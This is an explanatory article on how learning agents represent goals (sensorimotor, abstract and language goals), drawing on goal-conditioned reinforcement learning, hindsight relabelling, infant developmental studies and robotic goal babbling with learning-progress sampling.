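# Goal representations in learning agents: sensorimotor, abstract and language goals

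## What is a goal for a learning agent?

A learning agent is a computer program, sometimes one that controls a robot, whose behaviour improves with experience. Many such agents have to handle more than one goal, so they need an internal representation of the current one. A robot arm, for example, may have to put a cup on any spot on a table or carry out any of a few hundred instructions. Engineers have tried several kinds of representation. A *sensorimotor goal* specifies something the agent senses or moves, such as a camera image or a hand position. An *abstract goal* specifies a property or relation, such as one block lying next to another, and leaves the other details of the scene open. A *language goal* is a sentence. The choice affects how easily an agent can practise and check its own success, and how easily a person can tell it what to do.

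Most work on goals in learning agents comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical signal, and from developmental robotics, which builds models of how children learn. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) survey the overlap between the two fields in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They call agents that set their own goals and learn to achieve them "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end".

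### One goal, then many

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is the situation of the agent and its environment at a given moment. The *state space* is the set of all such situations, as the agent's designers describe them. In each state the agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a given state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to maximize the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

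This scheme has no explicit goal, and the simplest way to add one is to encode it in the reward. Leslie Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* (1993) describes "goals of achievement", where the goal situation yields a positive reward and every other situation yields zero. With discounting, the agent learns to prefer shorter routes to the goal. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.59 at the start when it arrives after five steps, and about 0.35 when it arrives after ten.

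A policy learned this way serves one goal, so the agent has to learn again if the goal moves. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) addresses the case where the goal keeps changing. Its DG-learning algorithm is related to Q-learning, the standard method for estimating how much future reward each action will bring, but it applies what it has learned about one goal to others. It outperformed Q-learning in a moderately large artificial world with some randomness. Horde, an architecture from 2011, went further in the same direction by learning a separate estimate for every goal from one stream of experience.

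Most later work builds on replacing the collection of estimates with a single function. A *value function* V(s) estimates the reward that the agent can still expect from state s. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained neural networks to compute V(s, g), the value of state s for goal g. Similarly, a *goal-conditioned policy* chooses actions based on both the current state and a goal. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022) distinguish the field from standard reinforcement learning by this extra input.

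This lets the agent handle goals it has never trained on. Schaul and colleagues put known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, then compressed the table into a short vector for each row and each column. They trained one network to produce the state vectors and another to produce the goal vectors. In a maze of four rooms, they trained only on goals in three of the rooms, and the resulting function still led the agent to goals in the fourth. This worked because a goal in that maze was itself a state, with the same features, and training had already covered states in the fourth room. The researchers supplied the true values, so the experiment is evidence about generalisation between goals but provides little evidence about learning by trial and error, which they tested separately. The paper deliberately leaves aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from,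 and how they are represented".

### A definition from psychology and one from engineering

Psychologists had to define goals well before engineers did. Elliot and Fryer (2008), quoted by Colas and colleagues, define a goal as "a cognitive representation of a future object" that an organism has committed itself to approaching or avoiding. According to Gollwitzer, Kappes and Oettingen (2011), earlier behaviourists in animal psychology used "goal" to mean the incentive itself, such as food or a sudden loud noise. Elliot and Fryer's definition places the goal in the organism rather than in the world, so an organism can have a goal when nothing in its surroundings corresponds to it yet.

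Ordinary reinforcement learning looks rather like the behaviourist picture: rewards arrive from outside, and the agent has no access to the function that produces them. Colas and colleagues move the goal inside. They define a goal as a pair

g = (z, R)

where z is the *goal embedding*, a vector that stands for the goal inside the agent, and R is the *goal-achievement function*, which takes a state and returns whether, or how nearly, that state achieves the goal. The goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and z, and returns an action.

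A goal needs both z and R. By itself, the vector (3, 4) could be a target position or a pair of weights. R defines success, and the policy determines how the agent pursues it. An agent with R but no z could recognise success but could not direct its behaviour towards one goal rather than another.

The match with the psychological definition is fairly good, except on commitment and avoidance. Commitment means only that z usually stays the same for a whole episode. Avoidance is partly lost. Colas and colleagues leave out the words "or avoid" when they repeat Elliot and Fryer's definition in their list of terms. An agent can treat "the blocks are apart" as a goal, but "never let the blocks touch" concerns a whole history, so no single state can show that the agent has achieved it.

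### The encoding of a goal and the states that satisfy it

For any goal that is either achieved or not, R divides the state space in two, and the states in which the goal is achieved form its *satisfying set*. In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) define a goal as such a set, an "equivalence set of world states" that an agent desires to bring about through its own action. States in the set may differ in any way that does not matter to the goal, such as the temperature of the room in which a robot arm is reaching for something. Requiring the agent's own action excludes mere wishes, such as a wish for sunny weather.

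The set of states that satisfy a goal is distinct from the goal's encoding z, since one set can have several encodings. "Red next to blue" and "blue next to red" encode the same set, and a list of coordinates can encode the same set as a photograph of the same layout.

The *goal space* is the set of goals an agent can be given or can set itself, and most designers take it from the state space. Sometimes the goals are complete states, as in the four-room maze, but more often they are a few features of the state. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used a simulated robot arm whose state included the angle and velocity of every joint and the position, rotation and velocity of every object. A goal consisted of three numbers, the target position of one object. The arm could finish in any posture as long as the object ended up within 7 cm of the target for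 pushing, or 20 cm for sliding. This approach is attractive because the agent already measures everything it needs to check the goal, in the same coordinates as the goal.

A small example shows the difference between encodings and satisfying sets. A red block and a blue block lie in different cells of a 10 by 10 grid. The red block can be in any of the 100 cells and the blue block in any of the other 99, so there are 9,900 states.

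| Goal | States that satisfy it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red at (3,4), blue at (3,5) | 1 | Both cells are fixed |
| Red at (3,4) | 99 | Blue can be in any other cell |
| Red next to blue, sharing an edge | 360 | 180 pairs of cells share an edge, with two ways to fill each |
| Red next to blue, diagonals included | 684 | 162 more pairs touch at a corner, with two ways to fill each |

An abstract goal leaves some details of the final state open, so the agent can choose a state that is easy to reach. Suppose red starts at (8,8) and blue at (8,6), and the agent moves one block by one cell at a time. Reaching "red at (3,4), blue at (3,5)" takes nine moves for red and six for blue, while reaching "red next to blue" takes a single move, red to (8,7). The agent is also much more likely to reach the relation by chance, which matters early in training. If blocks count as adjacent when they share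 an edge, a random layout satisfies the relation about once in 28 tries, compared with once in 9,900 for the complete state.

These goals can't all be ranked on a single scale from concrete to abstract. "Red at (3,4)" specifies the red block's position but not whether the blue block is beside it, while "red next to blue" specifies only that relation. If the blocks must share an edge, only four states satisfy both goals.

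The last two rows of the table are two readings of the same sentence. "Red next to blue" has 360 satisfying states if only shared edges count and 684 if diagonals count too, and the wording fits both. If a person means shared edges but the agent's goal-achievement function accepts diagonals, the agent registers success in 324 layouts where the person sees failure. Coordinates rule out that kind of misunderstanding. Each reading of the sentence is exact, but translating the words into the function R introduces ambiguity. Someone has to resolve it, either by writing the function or by supplying the examples from which the agent learns it.

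### Four types of goal and their reward functions

Colas and colleagues sort the goals in the literature into four types by the encoding and reward function each requires. In their usage, the goal-achievement function is the reward function, with the goal as an extra input. The last column applies their types to the two blocks.

| Type | Encoding z | Reward function | With two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
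| Choice between objectives | N numbers, all 0 except a 1 for the objective in force | N separate functions, one for each objective | Either "red in a corner" or "blue in a corner" |
| Target features of a state | A point in the space of features | Minus the distance to the target, or 1 within some threshold and 0 outside it | Red at (3,4) |
| Abstract binary problem | Any expression of a constraint, including a sentence | A classifier that returns yes or no | Red next to blue |
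| Balance of objectives | A weight for each objective | The weighted sum of the separate rewards | 0.7 on closeness of the blocks, 0.3 on few moves |

In practice, these kinds of goals differ in what someone has to build. A choice between objectives requires a new reward function for each objective, so the list stays short. Target features require only a distance measure, and the same measure works for every goal in the space. A sensible measure is easy to define for block positions but hard to define for camera images. A binary problem requires a classifier. On the grid, the classifier is one line of code, since two blocks share an edge exactly when their row difference and column difference add up to 1. For free sentences about camera images, nobody can write the classifier by hand, so the agent has to learn it from examples. Two of the systems in the survey did so, one from an expert's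 dataset and the other from descriptions of the agent's own exploration.

A balance of objectives fits poorly with the other kinds of goal because no set of states satisfies it. However close together the blocks are and however few the moves, no state counts as done. Rolf and Asada would not call this a goal, because for them a goal specifies a particular value to reach, and "improvement" has no end. Colas and colleagues include it because their definition requires only that R measure progress. Their example is Agent57, a game-playing system that chooses before each episode how to mix the game's reward with a bonus the agent generates for itself. They read the mixing weight as a goal embedding, though they acknowledge that the system's designers never speak of goals. The word seems less useful when stretched this far, because a person can ask an agent to put red next to blue and then check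 whether it did, but no such check exists for a mixing weight.

### Hindsight relabelling

Rewards that come only on success have a well-known drawback: an agent that never succeeds never learns anything. *Hindsight relabelling* gets round this by training on a past attempt as if the outcome it reached had been its goal. Colas and colleagues trace the idea back to Kaelbling's 1993 paper, but it was the algorithm of Andrychowicz and colleagues that made it standard. With the two blocks and complete states as goals, it runs like this:

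1. The agent receives the goal "red at (3,4), blue at (3,5)" and acts for twenty steps. It ends with red at (7,2) and blue at (5,5). The reward was −1 at every step, so nothing in the record separates useful actions from useless ones.
2. The program stores every transition (state, action, next state) together with the goal and the reward.
3. It finds a goal that the final state does satisfy, here "red at (7,2), blue at (5,5)".
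4. It stores the same transitions again with this substitute goal and works out the rewards afresh. The last transition now earns 0 instead of −1.
5. Training draws on both sets of records. The agent learns something about reaching (7,2) and (5,5), and since one network handles all goals, some of that carries over to neighbouring ones.

The substitution is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not what those actions do to the blocks. It requires an off-policy learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen.

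Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried relabelling on a toy problem in which the state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a particular row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion states, so a standard learner has no realistic chance of reaching the goal by accident. Their baseline solved the task with up to 13 bits, and adding relabelling raised that limit to 50.

They then tested three tasks with the simulated arm: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it in the air. The learner solved all three almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. For picking up, they started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, though they later found this unnecessary if some of the targets lay on the table. The best substitute goals were states that the agent reached later in the same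 episode, and the worst were states picked at random from all of training. On a physical robot, the pick-up policy succeeded in two of five trials, then in five of five after the researchers retrained it with some noise in the observations. Five trials is very few, but it is believable that the noise helped.

When the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that rose as the object came closer to its target, the learner failed on every task, with or without relabelling. They suggest that such a reward penalises clumsy early attempts, and some of their agents learned not to touch the box. So the distance between state and goal, which target-feature goals conveniently provide, may be more useful for deciding whether the agent has succeeded than for guiding it towards the goal. However, they tried only simple distance formulas, and a better-designed one might have worked.

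Step 3 lets the program relabel easily, without new experience or human help, because the method assumes a mapping from any state to a goal that the state satisfies. If goals are complete states, the mapping copies the whole state, and if goals are positions of the red block, it copies only the two numbers that give the block's position.

Mapping a final state to a goal it satisfies works less well for the relation. If "red next to blue" is the only relational goal and "next to" means sharing an edge, 9,540 of the 9,900 states don't satisfy it, so an attempt that ends in one of them provides no substitute goal. Adding "red not next to blue" gives those states a goal, but most failures then train the agent on a goal that takes no skill to reach. With language goals, any layout satisfies many sentences, but a person or program has to look at the final state and produce one.

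### The problem that Sigaud and colleagues pose

Goals from the state space are easy to practise and check. But Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that an ordinary person would struggle to teach an agent that has only such goals, because these goals are too concrete for natural communication. Somebody who says "put the red block close to the blue block" does not have one layout in mind, and infinitely many would do. To instruct the agent in its own terms, the person would have to pick one layout and state its coordinates, and the agent might then make fifteen moves when one would have been enough.

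An agent's goals can be sentences, as in IMAGINE, which learns from a simulated tutor's descriptions of what it has just done. Sigaud and colleagues object that this approach cannot account for infants, who learn to aim at sensorimotor goals before they master language.

How much these two objections matter depends on what the agent is for. An engineer who wants a warehouse robot that follows orders can ignore the one about infants, because a robot need not develop in the same order as a child. The objection about concreteness matters only when a person has to state the goal, which is not the case for an agent practising alone in a simulator. Sigaud and colleagues, however, want a single agent that first plays on its own and later takes instruction. Neither coordinates nor sentences alone are enough for that agent, and the design they favour, used in an agent named DECSTR, adds an intermediate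 layer of yes-or-no relations between objects.

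## What do infants aim at before they can speak?

Sigaud and colleagues' objection to purely linguistic goals depends on the claim that infants aim at things they can sense or move before they can follow a sentence. Most children say their first words at around twelve months, so the evidence has to come mainly from the first year. Babies of that age can't report what they want, so researchers have to infer it from how they move and where they look, and some of those inferences are much more reliable than others.

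### Keeping a hand in view

Newborns often wave their arms, and psychologists long attributed this to reflexes or excitement. Van der Meer (1992), in *Development of Prospective Control of Reaching in Infants*, tested that view by using small weights to pull on babies' wrists. Twelve babies, aged between 10 days and 6 weeks, lay on their backs with their heads turned to one side, so each could see only one arm. Strings ran from both wrists over pulleys at the foot of the bed and pulled the arms towards the toes with a force of 0, 10 or 25% of the arm's weight. Each baby had eight 30-second trials at each setting.

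Without weights, the two hands moved at about the same height. As the weight increased, the hand the baby couldn't see sank towards the toes, while the visible hand stayed roughly where it was and kept moving. The visible hand was also further from the body, where the string had more leverage, so it was if anything harder to hold up.

Muscle tone might explain this, since a newborn's arm is often stiffer on the side the baby faces. Van der Meer therefore repeated the experiment with six other babies, aged 3 to 6 weeks, and put cardboard screens beside their heads to hide both arms. This time both hands sank, so facing the arm was not enough to keep it up. The group was small, but the difference from the first experiment was statistically clear.

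Van der Meer, van der Weel and Lee published a related experiment in *Science* in 1995. Their newborns sometimes saw the opposite arm on a video monitor instead of the arm they were facing. According to *The Functional Significance of Early Infant Behaviour*, a page from van der Meer's laboratory at NTNU in Norway, the babies resisted the pull only on an arm they could see, directly or on the monitor.

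This behaviour fits two goals. The baby may be trying to keep its hand in view, or it may be trying to keep its arm in its usual place and need vision to notice when the arm slips. A later experiment favours the first explanation. Newborns lay in the dark with a narrow beam of light passing over the nose or chest, and they controlled the position and speed of the arm to keep the hand in the light. "Hand in view" would be a sensorimotor goal, though its satisfying set is large because many arm positions keep the hand in view.

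Van der Meer suggests in her thesis that arm-waving helps babies learn the dimensions of their own bodies, which they will need for reaching. In an interview with Norwegian SciTech News, *Babies are born to learn and they learn by moving* (2026), she goes further and calls the movements "already voluntary and intentional". That is hard to establish from compensation alone, since a thermostat also resists disturbances. In *Prospective organization of neonatal arm movements*, Delafield‐Butt, Freer and colleagues (2018) recorded 480 arm movements by full-term newborns and examined their form to test whether babies control them with an end point in view. They accept that some newborn arm movements are true reflexes, such as flinging out the arms when the baby suddenly drops, but argue that most are not.

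### Reaching for objects

Reaching involves a target outside the body. In 1970 Bower and colleagues reported that 70% of newborns' arm extensions came within five degrees of an object in front of them, but other laboratories failed to replicate this. In 1982 Claes von Hofsten recorded newborns' arm movements in three dimensions and found, as van der Meer summarises it, that their hands came closer to an attractive object when they were looking at it. This is some coordination of eye and hand, but far short of grasping. Reliable reaching emerges at about four months, and researchers still debate its origins. *Mapping the feel of the arm with the sight of the object* treats von Hofsten's result as one possible starting point, from which infants would gradually learn to bring the hand to wherever they are already looking.

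In 1980, von Hofsten reported that even 18-week-old infants reaching for a moving object aimed ahead of it. Mathew and Cook objected in 1990 that the infants could be aiming at the object's current position and correcting as they went.

Hiding the object is one way to separate these explanations. Van der Meer had six infants of about eleven months catch a toy that slid along a track and passed behind a small screen just before it came within reach. On average, each infant's gaze had reached the far edge of the screen, and the hand had started forward, before the toy disappeared. She analysed 152 reaches but left out the few in which the infant missed, which may somewhat overstate how well the infants anticipated the toy. Even so, they were preparing for a position that the toy had not yet reached. Two infants whom she followed from 20 weeks anticipated the toy with their gaze from the start,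 but with their hands only much later.

### Making a mobile move

In 1969 Rovee and Rovee tied a silk cord from a baby's ankle to an overhead mobile, so that kicking made its wooden figures swing and knock together. *The coordination dynamics of mobile conjugate reinforcement* (Kelso and Fuchs, 2016) describes the experiment, which involved 18 infants aged 9 to 12 weeks and had three phases: watching the mobile without control of it, kicking with the cord attached, and watching again. Within five minutes of gaining control, infants were kicking three times as often as a comparison group who saw and heard the same things regardless of their kicks, so excitement at a moving mobile doesn't alone explain the kicking. In a 1978 follow-up, three-month-olds who had learned with the right leg switched to the left when the experimenters moved control to that leg.

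It is tempting to say that the infant wants the mobile to move. Kelso and Fuchs, however, reproduce the rise in kicking with three equations, none of which contains a target:

ẍ + ẋ(γ + αx²) + x(ω₀² + δx²) = 0

ÿ + εẏ + Ω₀²y = cx

δ̇ = ay² − κδ

Here x is the position of the leg, y is the position of the mobile, and dots mark rates of change. The first equation describes a leg that swings back and forth by itself, faster when δ is larger. The second describes a mobile that the leg drives through a cord of strength c. In the third, movement of the mobile raises δ at a rate that depends on the infant's attention (a), and δ fades at rate κ. Kicking moves the mobile, which speeds up the kicking, which moves the mobile more, until δ fades as fast as the mobile's movement raises it. When the experimenter unties the cord, c becomes 0, the mobile comes to rest and δ fades, so the kicking should slow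 down.

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, tracked the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months, a hundred times a second, through four phases. The mobile first hung still, then moved when the experimenter switched it on, then moved in response to one of the infant's feet for up to six minutes, and finally hung still again with the foot disconnected.

Infants moved 34% less when the experimenter switched the mobile on, which counts against the idea that its motion simply stimulates kicking. When the infants controlled the mobile themselves, their feet moved an average of 6.4 metres in the first minute and 10.1 metres in their most active minute. After they were disconnected from it, they kept moving at 10.3 metres a minute. Sloan and colleagues interpret this continued movement as the infants expecting the mobile to respond and trying to restore that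 response.

That reading is open to doubt. The infants averaged 6.1 metres a minute while the experimenter ran the mobile. If that is the level after the 34% fall, they had started at about 9.2 metres a minute, when the mobile was also still. The rate after disconnection would then be only about 12% above the starting rate, and some of that movement may just be infants resuming their normal activity once the mobile stopped. Animals also commonly persist after rewards stop, so the infants' persistence doesn't rule out reinforcement.

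The timing of the movements is more suggestive. While they controlled the mobile, infants typically moved for about three seconds and then paused for about two. Sloan and colleagues point out that these pauses can inform the baby, because a baby who never stopped kicking couldn't tell whether something else was moving the mobile. One boy's rate of foot movement nearly doubled at around 95 seconds, and he later settled into short, fast kicks that each turned the mobile about twice. A girl who met the same standard criterion for learning was still speeding up gradually after six minutes. The boy's pattern looks more like control of an outcome than a general rise in activity, but he is only one of 16 infants. A later machine-learning study of the same task, *Artificial intelligence detects awareness of functional relation with the environment*, still describes the roots of goal-directed action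 as "largely unexplored".

### Goal or habit?

Animal psychologists use the *devaluation test* to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers because that response was rewarded in the past. A goal-directed action depends on what outcome the animal expects and whether it wants that outcome now. The test changes the outcome's value without giving the animal any new experience of the action.

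In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) taught rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. They had no chance to learn that pressing now led to something unpleasant, so they must have combined their memory of what the lever used to produce with their new dislike of it. Adams found a year later that rats trained with 500 rewarded presses kept pressing despite the aversion, unlike rats trained with 100. The same action can evidently start out goal-directed and become a habit.

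An experimenter could let infants get thoroughly bored with the mobile while their feet are not tied to it, then attach the cord to a mobile that no longer responds. If the infants had been kicking to see the mobile move, they should kick less than infants who were not bored. Sloan and colleagues disconnected the mobile without changing how much the infants valued it, which cannot distinguish the two explanations.

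Kenward, Folke and colleagues (2009), in *Goal Directedness and Decision Making in Infants*, tested older children by raising an object's value instead of lowering it. Children learned to press a button to get an object out of a box, and the experimenters then made the object more valuable to some of them. When the object disappeared again, 24-month-olds in that group pressed the button more often than those in the control group, but 14- and 19-month-olds did not. The younger children may have forgotten what the button did, or may not have come to want the object more, so their negative result is weak evidence. But two-year-olds already talk, so this stricter test has not shown that children have goals before language.

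Kenward and colleagues separate two meanings of "goal-directed". The first is organising a movement around a physical target, which they accept even in newborns. The second is choosing the target by combining knowledge of outcomes with current desires. Reaching is good evidence for the first, because an infant adjusts the reach when the object moves, much as a goal-conditioned policy changes its actions when its goal input changes. This supports the claim that sensorimotor targets come before sentences, but it doesn't show that infants choose among those targets as an autotelic agent must.

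### Recognising a goal in someone else

Other researchers have studied when infants see people's actions as aimed at something. In *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach* (1998), Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand grasping one of two toys until they lost interest. She then swapped the toys' positions. In some trials the hand took a new path to the same toy, and in others it took the old path to the other toy. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, and five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The effect disappeared when an inanimate object about the size of the arm touched the toy instead.

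Longer looking suggests that the infants had noticed which toy the person was trying to get, and that this mattered more to them than the path of the arm. It isn't direct evidence of the infants' own goals, because an infant could in principle pursue goals without recognising them in anyone else, as most robots do.

Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) nevertheless found a connection between the two. They gave three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp well, Velcro mittens that stuck to toys. Infants who had used the mittens before watching a similar scene looked longer when the actor reached for a new toy, while infants who watched first did not. Acting on objects apparently helped them see someone else's reach as directed at an object.

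### Walking without a destination

Toddlers often seem to walk without trying to get to anything. Hoch, O'Grady and Adolph (2018), in *It's the Journey, Not the Destination*, put 15-month-olds in a room full of toys or in one with none, with caregivers present but not interacting with them. The infants walked just as much in the room without toys. In earlier observations by Adolph's group, 60 to 70% of walking bouts did not end near a toy, a caregiver or anything to climb on, and many lasted only one to three steps.

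Toys did affect how the infants moved. In the room with toys, they went further from their caregivers and visited more places, and their bouts of movement grew longer during the session. In the empty room, the bouts grew shorter and the infants revisited the same places. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress From Sitting to Walking*, which followed infants over time, found that as their locomotion developed, they directed more of their behaviour at particular targets and moved on to new targets more often.

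These results are compatible, because infants may set off with nowhere in mind, come across a ball and only then decide to push it. Hoch and colleagues' experiment is good evidence against the assumption that distant objects prompt most infant walking, but weaker evidence against goals in general. An infant may want to be moving or to practise balancing, and researchers looking for a destination would miss either goal. But a hidden goal can be proposed for any behaviour, so these would need evidence of their own. The finding matters to engineers who build robots that explore like infants, because it suggests that some useful experience comes from movement with no target chosen in advance.

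### Concepts before words

So far the candidates for infant goals have all been things a baby can sense or move, such as a visible hand or a swinging mobile. This fits Jean Piaget's view that children know the world only through perception and action until well into their second year. But in *How to Build a Baby: II* (1992), Jean Mandler proposed that infants form simple concepts much earlier, by attending closely to events and redescribing them without most of the detail. A spoon going into a bowl and an arm going into a sleeve look very different, but both can be redescribed as one thing entering another. Mandler called these descriptions *image schemas*. They include containment, contact and the path something moves along, and she thought words such as "in" later attach to them.

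Infants seem to notice spatial relations between objects. Casasola, Cohen and Chiarello (2003) showed six-month-olds four pairs of objects, each with one object inside the other, until the infants lost interest. The infants then looked longer at an unfamiliar relation than at a new pair of objects in the familiar relation. A second experiment checked that they weren't just responding to one object partly hiding the other.

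Critics have questioned whether such results require concepts. Quinn and Eimas argued that ordinary perceptual learning, gradually enriched, can produce the categories that Mandler attributes to a separate process. Part of her evidence was that infants treat toy animals and toy vehicles as different kinds, even birds and aeroplanes, which look rather alike. But when Rakison and Butterworth (1998) gave children in their second year toys with altered legs and wheels, the children tended to group them by those parts. This is a real problem for the evidence from animals and vehicles, but less of a problem for the evidence from containment, where the objects changed and the relation stayed the same.

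In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Susan Carey objects that spatial descriptions contain too little information. However carefully an infant redescribes the path of a moving thing, the description will not include that the thing wants or causes something. Carey concludes that infants must start with richer concepts of agents and causes. This seems right about agency, but the objection does not apply to containment and contact, which are spatial relations.

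Languages also divide space differently. Choi and Bowerman (1991) showed that the Korean verb *kkita* covers many kinds of tight fit, including a ring on a finger and a cassette in its case, whereas English uses "on" for the first and "in" for the second. An infant's concept of containment therefore can't simply become the meaning of a word, and the child still has to learn which spatial distinctions its language marks.

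If Mandler is even partly right, infants have the materials for abstract goals before they can form sentences, so it is too simple to say that sensorimotor goals lead to language and only then to abstraction. DECSTR's yes-or-no relations are based partly on her proposal. But recognising containment on a screen is different from trying to bring it about. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lists putting a block in a cup as a milestone for twelve months, when most children say only a word or two. A child who does this may want the block inside, wherever in the cup it lands, or may be repeating a movement that has worked with that cup before. Giving the child an unfamiliar container that requires a different movement would help distinguish these explanations.

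## How does an agent build its own space of sensorimotor goals?

Infants spend weeks trying to get their hands to objects before they can do it. Developmental roboticists have built robots that learn in a similar way, by aiming at things they can't yet reach. In the first such systems, an engineer defined the positions that served as goals. Later systems took their goals from camera images, so nobody had to specify which features of a scene mattered.

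### Aiming at positions

To put its hand somewhere, a robot needs an *inverse model*, a function that takes a desired hand position and returns joint angles that produce it. The traditional way to learn one is *motor babbling*, in which the robot sets its joints at random, records where the hand ends up, and fits a function to the results.

An agent that tries random joint settings can fail to learn how to reach a position when many settings give the same one. *Goal Babbling Permits Direct Learning of Inverse Kinematics* (Rolf, Steil and Gienger, 2010) illustrates the problem with a two-joint arm, 1 m long, for which only the height of the hand matters. If each segment is 50 cm long, the hand is 50 cm above the shoulder when the first segment points straight up and the second is horizontal, and also when the first is horizontal and the second points straight up. A learner that averages the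 joint angles of these two postures gets a straight arm at 45 degrees, with the hand at about 71 cm. Extra joints also make random search impractical, because a 50-joint arm with ten settings per joint has 10⁵⁰ postures.

In *goal babbling*, the robot repeatedly tries to reach positions, using whatever inverse model it has so far:

1. The model starts by returning roughly the same resting posture for every target.
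2. The program picks two targets and moves along the straight line between them. At each point the model sets the joints, with a small random disturbance added.
3. The program records the joint angles and where the hand actually went. If the robot aimed at 30 cm and reached 22 cm, it now has a correct example for 22 cm.
4. Each example gets a weight. The weight is high if the hand moved in the intended direction, and if it moved a long way for the amount of joint movement.
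5. The program refits the model to the examples, adds the resting posture as one more example, and starts again.

The weights solve the averaging problem. Two conflicting postures for one hand position can appear on the same straight path only if the hand doubles back, or if the joints move while the hand stays still. Both cases get low weights, so the model learns one of the postures. The random disturbance is also necessary. Without it, a model that returned the same posture for every target would produce data for only one hand position. That posture would be correct for that position, so the model would have no error to learn from.

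Rolf and colleagues tested simulated arms with up to 50 joints, with 20 runs per setting, and every run succeeded. When only height mattered, the 50-joint arm was accurate to about 2 cm after 10,000 rounds of training. Rolf and Steil report in *Goal Babbling* that the number of movements needed to reduce the error to 10% barely rises between 2 and 50 joints. This makes sense because the robot needs only one posture for each position.

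*From exploration to control* (2019) notes that goal babbling methods learn a single way to reach each goal, which is a problem if something blocks that way. Other ways of reaching the same goal can also be useful. For example, a muscle-driven arm can hold the same position stiffly or loosely, depending on how hard opposing muscles pull. In *Local Online Motor Babbling* (2019), Liu, Hitzmann and colleagues therefore first ran goal babbling on such an arm, with ten degrees of freedom, and then searched around individual goals for other muscle commands that reached them.

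### Choosing goals by learning progress

Rolf and colleagues picked targets at random from a set that they knew the robot could reach. When that set is unknown, a robot that practices random targets wastes time on positions it has already mastered and on others it can never reach. In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013), Baranes and Oudeyer let the robot choose its goals by *learning progress*, the rate at which its performance is changing.

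Their system divides the goal space into regions. For the simulated arm, the competence of an attempt is the final distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, with a minus sign, so it runs from −1 (no closer) to 0 (reached). The interest of a region compares the older and newer halves of its last ζ attempts:

interest = |sum of older competences − sum of newer competences| / ζ

The next table applies this formula to four invented regions of equal size, with ζ = 8.

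| Region | Average competence, older four | Average competence, newer four | Interest | Share of new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 5% |
| Improving fast | −0.80 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 69% |
| Improving slowly | −0.60 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 21% |
| Out of reach | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0 | 5% |

With Baranes and Oudeyer's typical settings, the robot draws 70% of its goals from regions chosen in proportion to their interest, and 20% from anywhere. For the remaining 10%, it picks a region by interest and sets a goal close to its worst attempt there. If it chose goals by largest error instead, it would spend its time on the region it can't reach, and if it chose them by success, it would stay in the region it has mastered. Once performance in the fast-improving region levels off, that region's interest falls to zero and the robot moves on to others. Because interest depends on the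 absolute value of the change in performance, the robot also practices in regions where it is getting worse, which is useful if a joint breaks.

Baranes and Oudeyer compared four strategies on a simulated arm with 15 joints, testing each on 100 reachable positions over 15 runs. When the goal space roughly matched the arm's reach, goals chosen by progress worked best, followed by random goals. Both beat random motor commands and a system that chose motor commands by how fast its predictions were improving. When the goal space was 100 times larger than the reachable area, only progress-based goals led to efficient learning. At 400 and 900 times the reachable area, even progress-based goals did worse than random motor commands.

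The number of joints mattered too. When most goals were out of reach, a 7-joint arm learned better from random motor commands than from random goals for much of its training, though progress-based goals beat both. With 15 or 30 joints, random goals were better than random commands. This supports the argument from redundancy, that aiming at goals helps most when there are many ways to reach each one.

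The absolute value can also mislead the robot. Early in one run, it practised almost entirely on positions it could not reach. Its regions were still large, and some contained a thin reachable strip where the first attempts had gone well. Later attempts in those regions failed, so average competence fell, and under the formula the fall counted as interesting. The robot recovered as it split the regions more finely. Baranes and Oudeyer conclude that a person still has to set at least rough limits on the goal space.

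### The autotelic loop

Goal babbling and progress-based sampling both fit a general loop, which later autotelic agents use with neural networks:

1. **Sample a goal.** The agent draws a goal from its goal space, at random or by a rule such as learning progress.
2. **Act.** The goal-conditioned policy tries to achieve it, usually with some random variation.
3. **Relabel.** The agent applies hindsight relabelling to the attempt.
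4. **Update.** The agent improves its policy with these records. It may also update its estimates of competence, its goal space and its goal-achievement function.

The robotics work already used versions of relabelling. When Rolf's robot aimed at one height and reached another, it learned about the height it reached. In some of their experiments, Baranes and Oudeyer counted every position the hand passed through as a goal achieved with full competence.

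Colas and colleagues call the drive behind this loop *competence-based* motivation, because the agent earns reward by achieving goals it has set itself. They contrast it with *knowledge-based* motivation, which rewards an agent for encountering something new or surprising. An agent with knowledge-based motivation may explore widely, but it needs no representation of goals, so a person has no obvious way to tell it later to return to a particular state.

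### From coordinates to camera images

In these experiments the robot chose among target values of a variable that engineers had selected. In *Goal Babbling with Direction Sampling for simultaneous exploration and learning*, Rayyes and Steil had the robot pick a direction at random and generate goals along it, so targets no longer had to be listed in advance, but a person still had to decide that goals were hand positions.

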